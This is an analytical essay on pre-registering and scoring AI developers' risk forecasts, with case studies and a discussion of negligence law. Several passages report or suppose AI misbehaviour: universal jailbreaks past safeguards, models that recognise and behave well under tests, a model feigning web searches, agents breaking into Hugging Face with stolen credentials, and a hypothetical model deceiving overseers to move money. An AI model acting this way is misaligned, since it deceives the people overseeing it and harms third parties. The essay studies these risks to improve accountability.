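The simplest way to show when a forecast was made and prevent later changes is to publish it in a public registry run by somebody else. For many failures this does no harm. Attackers learn nothing, for example, from a statement that an attack might kill more than 50 people. An explanation of how the attack could happen would be dangerous, so a developer can publish the outcome, deadline and probability and keep the explanation sealed. Sometimes the probability itself is sensitive. If a developer published a 40% chance that someone would defeat its classifiers by April, attackers would learn that it is worth trying.

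Developers may withhold more than they need to. According to The Next Web, the Claude model that reviewed the draft of Anthropic's August report objected in particular to one redaction, which removed all mention of an incident. The model considered the incident among the most informative about how Anthropic's AI systems behave, and argued that the company could have published a more abstract account of it.

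A developer can seal a forecast by depositing it with a trusted body, such as a regulator or an auditor. That body can read the text, check that it is a proper forecast, and release it on the agreed date even if the developer objects. But it then has to guard documents about the weak points of every major AI company.

A cryptographic hash avoids that problem because the text stays with the developer until release. The developer runs the forecast through a standard function such as SHA-256, which turns a document of any length into a 64-character hash, and publishes the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the hash or to find a second text with the same hash. When the developer later releases the forecast, anyone can run the function again and compare the results. The developer must add a long random string to the text before hashing it. Otherwise, if entries follow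 a standard template and only the probability is secret, an outsider could hash versions with 1%, 2%, 3% and so on until one matched.

A developer could still hash four versions of the same forecast, with probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 40%. After an accident, it could reveal the lowest to claim that the accident was a surprise, or the highest to claim that it had foreseen the risk. Nobody could tell from the other three hashes that they concerned the same failure.

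The registry can prevent this by accepting only one entry per developer for each failure and period, with a public label showing what the entry is about. The developer would have to open every entry on the due date, and the registry would give any unopened entry the worst possible score. Forecasts sealed elsewhere would not count. A depositary that also held the texts could check that the labels were accurate.

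Developers also need to be able to revise their forecasts, so the registry should accept updates and keep the earlier versions. Each version should state the date the developer filed it and the date its information ends. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, and Mowshowitz remarks that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

### How to score a forecast

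The most common scoring formula is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 6% scores 0.0036 if the event doesn't happen and 0.8836 if it does.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. Suppose a developer believes the probability is q and reports p. Its expected score is

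q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The developer's choice of p doesn't affect the last term, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when p = q. A developer that cares only about its score therefore does best by choosing p = q. But a company that also has to consider customers, regulators and lawsuits may accept a worse score in order to publish a less alarming number.

The Brier score also barely penalizes dishonest forecasts of rare events. If a developer believes the risk is 1% but reports 0.001%, a thousandth of that, its expected score rises from 0.0099 to 0.0100, which is only about 1% worse.

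The logarithmic score, also a proper scoring rule, is much harsher. The penalty is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The same understatement roughly doubles the expected penalty, from 0.056 to 0.115, and a developer that reported a probability of zero for something that then happened would get an infinite penalty. This score seems the better choice for catastrophic risks, although one unlucky accident can dominate a developer's whole record.

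Scores are comparable only when developers answer the same questions. A company could file a thousand forecasts of 1% for events that were never going to happen and get an almost perfect average score, while a competitor that forecast harder questions scored much worse. A registry would need a common list of failures that every developer has to forecast.

A developer's honest estimate of a risk can also rise only because the developer has become less certain. Suppose a company is 90% confident that a risk is 0.01% but thinks there is a 10% chance that it has misunderstood the problem and the risk is really 5%. It should report a probability of 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.5%, which is about fifty times the figure it thinks most likely. Anthropic cited "increased uncertainty" when it raised its misalignment rating in August, and by this reasoning that was a legitimate reason to raise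 it.

### Why rare events are hard to score

If an event has probability p on each of n independent occasions, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n occasions without an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate is roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming complication rates of zero for new keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths has shown only that the death rate is probably below 3%.

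To support a claim of "1 in 1,000" this way, a developer would need about 3,000 uneventful trials, and for "1 in 100,000" about 300,000. AI companies appear to have plenty of trials. The contractors on Anthropic's unprotected platforms produced about 133 million exchanges, and the company's review found no clear misuse. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about one misuse in 44 million exchanges.

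But the calculation should count people rather than exchanges, because one person's conversations are not independent of one another. That gives 3/50,000, or about one in 17,000. Even this figure is not very reassuring if none of the 50,000 people wanted to build a weapon, because then nobody tested what would happen when someone tried.

A short record supports even less. METR (2026) wrote in its review of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This is reasonable evidence to consider, but it is weak by itself. Five weeks without a major incident, for instance, would rule out only a weekly incident rate above about 45%.

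The upper limit is also a poor choice for the forecast itself. Suppose a developer lists ten failures and sees none of them in 1,000 trials. The limit for each is 0.3%, so adding them gives 3%. But because none of the ten occurred in those trials, the limit for all ten together is also 0.3%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the record with whatever else is known about the event, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". A developer that follows this advice has to use judgement, and the trials alone can't confirm that its judgement is sound.

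### The Space Shuttle as a test case

The Space Shuttle is a rare case in which two groups in one organisation gave very different odds of a catastrophe that then happened. Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while the working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He noted that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

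The first 24 flights all returned safely. This was almost certain if the managers were right and 79% likely if the engineers were right, so it gave hardly any reason to prefer one figure to the other. Challenger broke up on the 25th. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 1 in 4,000 on the managers' figure and 22% on the engineers'. The managers' estimate was so extreme that a single accident was enough to discredit it. If they had said 1 in 300, one accident would not have settled much.

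The shuttle fleet had flown 135 missions by the time the programme ended in 2011, according to NASA's *Space Shuttle*. NASA's *Shuttle Fleet Left Mark in Space, Hearts* describes the fleet's two losses, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the missions were independent and equally risky, the chance of two or more losses would be as follows.

| Estimate per flight | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights | Total Brier score | Total logarithmic score |
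|---|---|---|---|
| Managers: 1 in 100,000 | About one in a million | 2.00 | 23.0 |
| Engineers: 1 in 100 | 39% | 1.97 | 10.5 |

Lower scores are better. Even after thirty years and the deaths of fourteen astronauts, the Brier score would barely have separated a reasonable estimate from an absurd one, while the logarithmic score separates them clearly.

Some missions were riskier than others. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's later knowledge to recalculate how the risk changed over the program. It hardly improved over the first 25 flights and then fell in steps, mostly after the accidents had shown engineers what to fix. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, reports figures from the newspaper Florida Today: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011. If these figures are right,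 even the engineers had underestimated the risk by a factor of ten.

There is some reason to doubt those rates, however, because they imply that NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely. Either NASA was lucky, or analysts who knew about both accidents made the early flights look more dangerous than they were. The engineers' figure has the advantage that they gave it without knowing about Columbia.

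### Scoring smaller events that happen more often

AI developers can't wait for two catastrophes to find out whose estimates were sound. The usual remedy is to forecast precursor events as well. Feynman argued that if the Shuttle's real chance of disaster was not tiny, troubles and near failures would appear first, within a reasonable number of flights. Abaluck would apply his template to events and measures such as security incidents short of disaster, signs that a model can copy itself and run without human help, and scores on persuasion tests.

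Such events happen often enough to test calibration, or how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a developer gives 100 independent events a probability of 10% each, about ten should happen. If 20 happen, the developer has probably been underestimating them, because the chance of 20 or more would be under 1% if its forecasts were well calibrated. Abaluck's list of events includes the release dates of new models. These are a fair test for the outside evaluators in his scheme, but a developer would deserve little credit for predicting them because it decides its own release dates.

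Anthropic has made one forecast of this type. In May 2025 it estimated how often attackers would have access to a "universal jailbreak", a trick that reliably gets a model past its safeguards on a range of dangerous questions. It expected effective, publicly known jailbreaks of this kind to be available on "1 day out of 5–10, or less". In February 2026 it checked the forecast and reported that it knew of no such days in more than six months.

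That is better practice than most companies can show, but the result is hard to score. Because the forecast said "or less", zero days counts as a success, though it suggests that the main estimate was much too high. In a footnote, Anthropic also wrote that if its classifiers went down and harmful questions got answers, it would treat this as similar to a jailbreak being available, only worse. It expected such events to be rare. When it wrote this, the classifiers had been off for the contractors for about nine months. Anthropic had not specified in advance whether "down" includes being down for one group of users, so it is unclear whether those months count.

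A developer that forecasts precursors perfectly might still misjudge the risk of catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe that begins with a break-in is the chance of a break-in multiplied by the chance that a break-in leads to catastrophe. Developers can test their estimates of the first number many times a year, but they can only guess the second, and an error in that guess makes the forecast wrong by the same factor. If a developer thinks one break-in in 10,000 would end in catastrophe and the truth is one in 100, its forecast of the catastrophe will be a hundred times too low, even if its estimate for break-ins is exactly right.

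NASA made this kind of mistake with the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets. On several flights before Challenger, hot gas had eroded the seals, in one case to a depth of a third of their radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials said they had "a safety factor of three". They also had a formula that roughly fitted the past erosion, and they might have scored respectably using it to predict erosion on the next flight. But they did not understand why the erosion varied so much, so they had no sound basis for estimating how often it would go all the way through.

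## How the probabilities are estimated and how far they can be trusted

A developer can estimate the probability it files, such as 6%, by multiplying probabilities along a chain of events, asking experts, extrapolating from tests, or trying to calculate it from the model's internal workings. These methods suit different failures, and nobody can yet use the last one on a commercial model.

### Multiplying along a chain of events

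Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use probabilistic risk assessment. They map the sequences of events that could end in an accident, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier steps have happened, and multiply these to get the probability of the whole sequence. For pumps and valves, they can take the probabilities from failure records.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI. Assessors consider what harm each of a system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and tools could cause. They trace how the system could lead to each harm, collect test results and expert opinion, and place the harm's likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. The bands are broad because there is little history from which to calculate more exact figures. A workbook combines the estimates into a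 report card.

To see how the multiplication works and how it goes wrong, suppose a developer wants to know the chance that an AI agent breaks into an outside system during one test run.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to reach an outside system | 10% |
| The block on internet access fails | 5% |
| The monitoring fails to stop the agent in time | 10% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. This assumes the steps are independent. Suppose the block and the monitoring both rely on one settings file, and loading the wrong version, which happens in 2% of runs, disables both. Their overall failure rates can still be 5% and 10%, but they fail together in about 2.2% of runs instead of 0.5%, and the chance of a break-in rises to about 1 in 450. Suppose the agent also notices when nothing is stopping it. If it tries to get out in half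 of the runs with the wrong file, and slightly less often than before in the rest, the chance rises to about 1 in 100. That is twenty times the first estimate, even though every figure in the table is still correct as an average over all runs.

Anthropic's contractor platforms had a fault of this kind, in which one setting switched off both the blocking and the logging. The agent can also react, a problem that engineers don't have with valves. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an AI system can find and exploit ways of failing that its designers never considered, and that a neural network doesn't divide neatly into parts with known failure rates.

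Multiplying probabilities also multiplies their uncertainty, as it did in Anthropic's August estimate for novel weapons. If a developer knows each of three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, their product can vary by a factor of 1,000.

### The nuclear record

The best-known published estimate of this type is for nuclear power, and it can be compared with decades of later experience. The US Atomic Energy Commission started a study of reactor accidents in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*. American reactors of the relevant types had by then run for about 200 years in total without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only meltdown rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor per year.

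The study estimated the probability of a complete core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. That is 300 times lower than the record alone could support, so nearly all the reassurance came from the analysis. The study used fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from an accident to the combinations of equipment failures that could cause it.

Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, describes what followed in an article also called *The Reactor Safety Study*. The Atomic Energy Commission had wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, and the study's summary presented the low probabilities with more confidence than the limited data justified. It put an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion per year. Notes under the charts gave the uncertainty in the probabilities as a factor of five either way. A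 review led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The NRC disavowed the summary in January 1979, two months before the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

The United States had accumulated about 400 reactor-years by then, according to *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* (WASH-1400 is the study's report number). At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a meltdown by then was only 2%. But the study had identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as important causes, and both contributed to the accident. The small release of radioactivity was also consistent with its estimates. The accident revived interest in risk assessment, and the NRC came to use it mainly to find weaknesses in reactors.

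The worldwide record fits the 1975 estimate less well. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one event or three. At the 1975 rate, 0.5 to 0.75 events would be expected. The actual rate was 4 to 10 times the estimate, and even with 0.75 events expected, the chance of three or more is only about 4%. If the true rate was 1 in 4,000, the top of the 1975 study's factor-of-five range, the expected number is 2.5 to 3.75, which is consistent with the record.

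This comparison is a little unfair to Rasmussen's team. The list of accidents includes Chernobyl, whose Soviet design the study did not cover, and it counts partial as well as complete meltdowns. The team also applied the factor of five to its estimates of deaths and property damage, not specifically to meltdowns. Still, the central estimate looks several times too low, which is a serious error but far smaller than that of NASA's managers, who underestimated the Space Shuttle's risk by a factor of more than a thousand.

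Dependence between failures is one likely reason. The NRC later reported that experience had revealed links between systems and shared causes of failure that were "less well recognized" in 1975. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the standard calculation can't account for dependence between a reactor's protections and the events that set off an accident, so its estimate is too low. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that studies have almost universally found such assessments to underestimate the risk of accidents, often dramatically. It adds that engineers change reactors after each accident, so the next accident supposedly happens at a different kind of plant. This problem is much greater for AI developers, because they replace their models every few months.

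### Asking experts what a test score means

A developer often knows how well its model does on a test and wants to know what the result means for real-world risk. One way to estimate this is structured expert elicitation, which collects specialists' judgments while trying to limit their overconfidence and their influence on one another.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group succeeds at one step of a cyberattack. The group has already tricked its way into a large company's systems, and must now create and install malware. It can use a language model, and all the experts are told about the model is the hardest task it can solve from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Cybench measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human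 team took to solve it. The researchers chose five puzzles, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

The experts met online for two hours and spent about fifteen minutes on each puzzle. They read a description, wrote down a probability, saw the other answers, discussed them for five minutes and gave a final probability. The organisers averaged the final probabilities without requiring the experts to agree. All the experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI, an estimate that professional forecasters had supplied in an earlier project.

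The experts' estimate rose to 30–35% with the models available in 2024, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. The second range is wide largely because the organisers had split the experts into two groups, and the groups disagreed. For a puzzle that took the fastest humans about four hours, everyone whose answer counted in one group ended at 55% or 60%, and everyone in the other ended at 33%. The first group thought that a model this good would make up for the criminals' lack of skill. The second thought that isolated puzzles showed little about the messy work of real malware development. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more puzzles would not have settled this, and they recommend tests closer to the real task, such as trials that measure how much AI help improves people's performance.

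The groups are very small. The organisers invited twenty experts and seven answered every question, but two of those had misunderstood what was being asked, so their answers didn't count. Discussion may also have created some of the agreement within each group. On the easiest puzzle, one expert began at 75%, when nobody else was above 35%, and finished at 30%. Some participants said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had nudged them to raise their estimate each time.

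A successor, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), extends the approach to whole risk models, which often contain tens of quantities to estimate. The experts give a best guess and a confidence interval for each quantity at five levels of AI capability. They still answer twice, with a discussion in between, but over a longer period instead of in one sitting.

More time should reduce misunderstandings, but it doesn't make the answers easier to check. Nobody can count the criminal groups that try to write malware and fail, so the 25% starting point is as hard to test as the figures built on it. A developer that uses elicitation could make its forecast checkable by combining the experts' answers to predict something observable, such as the number of successful attacks in a year.

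### Extrapolating from tests to real use

For failures that happen during ordinary use, a developer can measure the model's behaviour directly. But a test may contain only a thousand requests, while a popular model receives billions a day.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast failures in real use by measuring how likely each request is to cause one. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still answer it once in 10,000 attempts. They call the chance of such an answer the request's elicitation probability, *p*, and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). They then take the ten highest scores, fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the number of requests, and extend the line to the number expected in real use.

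Suppose the worst of 100 requests gets a harmful answer with probability *p* = 1 in 10,000, and the worst of 1,000 requests with *p* = 1 in 1,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in requests, it reaches 3.9 at 100,000 requests. The developer would then predict that the worst of those requests gets a harmful answer about 2% of the time, without having seen a request that dangerous.

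Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

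They also extrapolated at most a thousandfold and drew the test requests and the "real" requests from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* adds that the regular pattern may reflect how harmfulness is spread across a particular set of prompts more than how a model behaves in a given situation.

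Measuring such small probabilities takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed with importance sampling, which generates more of the rare outputs and then gives each one less weight to correct for this. With 1,000 samples per request, its estimates mostly matched those that took 10,000 samples without this method.

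The best comparison of predictions with real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations. Ordinary conversations also have an advantage over purpose-built tests, because a model can often recognise the tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it identified at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests and mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests.

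For GPT-5.4, they registered three hypotheses in advance and fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates. This is close to a pre-registered risk forecast, except that the final predictions included a correction they made to the method after the release.

Over three model releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation may come from telling common kinds of misbehaviour from rare ones, which a developer could also do by looking at its previous model. Williams and colleagues hypothesised that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change from the previous model, but the results did not support this. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. It was more useful where rates had changed, doing better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate had moved by a factor of at least 1.5.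 It also beat predictions based on OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, as Williams and colleagues had also hypothesised, though by a narrow statistical margin.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues blame differences between the simulated setting and the real one, which better engineering may fix.

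An outside auditor could use a version of this method to make a rough check on a company's forecasts without seeing its users' data. When Williams and colleagues started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

The study did not compare forecasts for agents with how those agents later behaved in real use. The GPT-5.4 comparison excluded OpenAI's coding product, its business customers and its own staff, so it would not have covered a research model like the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case, while a billion real conversations would produce about a hundred.

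### Calculating the risk from inside the model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an example of one. It worries most about a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, because testers could run such a model millions of times and see nothing wrong.

In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, ARC proposes starting with a mathematical description of the possible inputs and working out, layer by layer, how likely different patterns of activity are inside the network. The last layer belongs to a separate program that labels each output as catastrophic or not, and the risk estimate is the probability that it labels an output catastrophic. ARC says it does not yet know how to build a program that labels outputs reliably.

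ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of the potential gain. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each has a probability of one in a million, and the model's structure shows that they are independent. The combined probability is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that only by running the model would take about 10¹⁸ attempts, but three million are enough to estimate the conditions separately. As in the chain of events, the result can be no more reliable than the evidence for independence.

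Early tests used tiny networks. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often models with one to four layers would produce a particular word or word fragment whose true probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Searching for inputs that triggered the output worked better than analysing the network's internal activity.

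Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested a new method for the same problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They found that searching for inputs often turned up nothing in the rarest cases and so gave an estimate of zero. The older internal method wrongly treated parts of the network's activity as independent, which mostly made its estimates too high. The new method often did better when errors in both directions were penalised about equally, but the older one could do better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer the high estimate, but a developer filing a forecast should not, because it is supposed to report what it believes.

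In 2026 ARC beat ordinary sampling for the first time on a broad class of networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes calculations that sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They could also estimate probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to measure, sometimes with an error below 30%. But the networks were untrained and had random settings. The underlying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), conjectures that a similar calculation can match any other method of estimation if it can use a record of the network's training, though nobody has shown this for trained networks in general.

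ARC's executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that nobody can predict from the internals of GPT-5.6 how often it will solve simple, randomly generated maths problems. A developer therefore can't use this method for a forecast today. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary.

### Whether probabilities of catastrophe mean anything

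The strongest doubts about such numbers concern human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing like extinction caused by AI has ever happened. The second is to use a reliable theory. Scientists can calculate how often large asteroids hit because they have observed thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers", and they note that informed people's estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more.

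They think a good track record would not help much, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and because it is hard to tell from scores whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first is better, even with the logarithmic score.

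If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities below 1%, the first would have about a 95% chance of being ahead after roughly a thousand forecasts. A registry could still collect that many forecasts about narrow failures from across the industry, but never about extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count a probability estimate without a justification as such a belief. The legal scholar Matthew Tokson objected a few weeks later, in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws, and that governments have long acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. He thinks governments can reasonably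 choose the policy with the least bad worst case when a technology carries a real but uncertain risk of catastrophe.

Tokson also thinks forecasters can estimate the probability of extinction in parts and then multiply the results. They could look at past progress in AI to judge whether somebody will build a system more capable than humans, at existing AI failures to judge whether it would pursue the wrong goals, and at species that humans have wiped out to judge what might happen next.

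His point about regulation is convincing, but it supports acting without a good estimate and doesn't show that the estimates are good. His multiplication is weaker because the steps depend on one another. The methods that make a system more capable may also affect its goals. An extinct bird is also a distant comparison for a species that designs its own successor. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an estimate built this way would depend mostly on the forecaster's judgement.

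Their objection is much weaker for the narrower failures that a developer might forecast. It barely applies to misbehaviour in ordinary conversations, where a company has millions of past cases to count and can check its prediction within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and think that forecasts may be useful to companies. Break-ins by AI agents are harder to forecast, because the known incidents are few and involve models that companies have already replaced. A forecast of 6% would rest partly on judgement, but a few years of such forecasts would show whether that judgement was good. For attacks with known weapons or malware, investigators can count past attacks, but how much AI adds to the risk remains largely a matter of opinion.

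The objection applies almost fully to novel weapons that could cause mass deaths, and fully to the loss of control over a superintelligent system. No current method can show that a developer's probability estimate for either risk is right to within a factor of ten, though the estimate would still be a record of what the company believed.

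## Foreseeability in negligence law and what a recorded probability would change

Someone injured by an AI system would probably sue its developer for negligence, meaning carelessness that causes harm. In common-law countries, including the United States, the claimant must prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of liability, which American lawyers also call proximate cause. Foreseeability can matter to duty, breach and scope, and a recorded forecast would be much more useful for some of these than for others.

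### Duty, breach and scope of liability

The best-known case on duty is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a small package out of his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and scales further along the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court rejected her claim by four votes to three. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the guards might have been careless with the man's package, but that nothing about it suggested a danger to someone standing so far away, so the railway had breached no duty to her. Judge William Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large and that courts should instead ask whether the injury was too remote from the carelessness.

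The Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, is closer to Andrews on this point. Under it, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of care, and courts consider foreseeability when deciding whether that duty was breached and how far liability extends. California's courts do consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, but only in broad terms, such as whether a type of conduct tends to cause a type of injury. A recorded probability of 6% or 0.1% would rarely affect that decision.

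The word "physical" could matter more, because courts are much more reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses than for injuries or damaged property. If an AI agent broke into a company's systems and copied its data, the company might therefore lose a negligence case even if the developer had forecast the break-in exactly.

A recorded probability is most relevant to breach. The Restatement's three main factors for judging whether someone took reasonable care are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of the precautions that would have reduced the risk. A forecast records the developer's own estimate of the likelihood of harm.

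The leading case outside the United States on scope of liability is *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)* (1961). In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Hot metal set fire to floating cotton waste, which ignited the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The Privy Council, the court in London that then heard appeals from Australia, accepted a finding that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf, but the court held that this did not make them liable for a fire, which was a different kind of damage.

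The Restatement reaches similar results with what it calls the risk standard. A defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct careless. A hunter who hands a loaded gun to a child is liable if the child shoots somebody, but not if the child drops the gun on her own toe, because the danger of a bruised toe isn't what made it careless to hand over the gun. Suppose a developer carelessly leaves its model's bioweapons classifiers switched off, and a user falls ill after following the model's bad diet advice. The missing classifiers would probably not make the developer liable for the illness, though the developer might be liable for another reason.

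### New AI failures and familiar kinds of harm

Courts ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact course of events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him severely. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that nobody would have expected an explosion, but held the Post Office liable because anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a paraffin lamp.

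This makes it harder for an AI developer to argue that an accident was too novel to foresee. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. Perhaps no one at OpenAI could have predicted that flaw, or that hundreds of agents would cooperate. But unauthorised access to another company's computers is a familiar kind of harm, and the agents were taking a test of their hacking skills at the time.

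However, the outcome depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, decided a year after *Hughes*, a worker let an asbestos-cement cover slip into a vat of very hot liquid. A splash might well have burned somebody, but the cover did no harm when it fell in. A minute or two later, a chemical reaction that no one then knew about made the liquid erupt, and it burned a man standing nearby. The English Court of Appeal held that his employer was not liable. He would presumably have won if the court had described the harm as "burns from hot liquid", which is about as broadly as the House of Lords had in effect described the harm from the lamp.

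Lawyers for an AI developer and its victims would have the same argument over how to describe the harm. If a model deceives its overseers and transfers money out of a bank, the bank can call this theft, while the developer can call it unprecedented, spontaneous deception by a machine. A pre-registered forecast would help even without its probability, because the developer has to describe the outcome before it knows which description will help its case. If its forecast covers "unauthorised transfers of more than $1 million by a model we operate", it can't easily claim later that it meant only transfers caused by human hackers.

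A catch-all entry, such as a 0.1% chance of contributing to more than 50 deaths in some way the developer hasn't listed, would be less useful to a claimant. The developer acknowledges that something might happen, but a court could find that the entry doesn't identify any kind of harm. The entry would be stronger evidence about breach, because a developer that expects surprises has a reason to adopt general protections, such as better monitoring.

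### When a small risk is too small to matter

A developer can foresee a risk and still be entitled to ignore it. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of a ground near Manchester and it struck Bessie Stone, standing in the road. The club knew this could happen, because players had hit balls into the road about six times in roughly thirty years. The House of Lords nevertheless held that the chance of a ball hitting somebody was so small that a reasonable club could disregard it. Balls reached the road only about once every five years, and injuries would have been rarer still because most of those balls would have landed in an empty road.

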